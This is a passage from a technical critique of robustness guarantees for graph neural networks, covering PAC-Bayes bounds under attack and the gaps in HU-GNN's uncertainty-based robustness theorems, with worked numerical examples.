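Here $m$ is the number of training graphs, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and KL measures how far the distribution around the trained weights is from one chosen before training. With 1,000 graphs, a δ of 0.05 and a KL of 100, this term adds 33 percentage points to the bound on the error. With a KL of 1,000, it adds 100 points, so the bound no longer rules out any error rate.

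Liang and colleagues replace the margins with their worst values under attack. They also let the noise vary by direction, so it can be larger where the output is less sensitive. This reduces the main dimension factor in the bound from the width of the network's layers to the number of classes.

Their attacker may change each node's features by a limited distance and replace the edges with any others. The bound includes the share of training graphs whose margins this attacker can make small, and that share may be large if the attacker can rewire every graph freely. The protection may therefore not be much broader than the other methods offer. Even a low bound would not identify which individual graphs are safe.

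Chernikova and colleagues also derive a bound on the difference between training and new data, this time from uncertain features. For a three-layer linear model on Cora, the measured difference was 6.0 and the bound was 433.

### HU-GNN's robustness claim

Choi and colleagues say that HU-GNN, the model that computes uncertainty for nodes, groups and the whole graph, has formal robustness bounds. The relevant theorem concerns a two-class graph in which most of a target node's direct neighbours belong to the other class, while a node two steps away shares the target's class with probability $q$ above 0.5. Under the theorem, the probability of error can be on the order of $(1-q)^k$, where $k$ relates to the number of such distant nodes.

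The theorem assumes that HU-GNN assigns high uncertainty to the misleading neighbours and that its groups include the helpful distant nodes. A proof of robustness would need to establish both. The formula also gives the probability that all $k$ distant nodes are misleading, if they are independent. But HU-GNN averages the members of a group, and the average can be wrong even when only most of them are misleading. With $q=0.6$ and five nodes, the formula gives an error of 1%, while a majority vote would be wrong 32% of the time.

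The theorem does not model an attacker or an attack budget. Choi and colleagues add that false edges raise uncertainty and that the model then gives those edges less weight, but they prove neither claim and cite earlier work only for the first. An attacker could also choose edges that change the nodes two steps away, and the theorem's assumption of independent probabilities would then no longer hold.

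The paper's other two theorems don't fill this gap. One bounds the error on new data and relies on uncertain neighbours having little influence. In the paper's example, a node with 100 neighbours, 90 of them highly uncertain, behaves as if it had about 10. But uncertainty can reduce a neighbour's relative weight by a factor of at most 2.7, so the 90 uncertain neighbours keep at least 77% of the total weight if the neighbours are otherwise equal.

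The remaining theorem states that the uncertainties converge under repeated updates, because each update shrinks the difference between any two sets of starting values. The paper's example is plain averaging over neighbours, which doesn't always shrink differences. If every node's uncertainty starts 0.1 higher, every average is also 0.1 higher. Even if the uncertainties did converge, they could converge to values that give the attacker's edges full weight.
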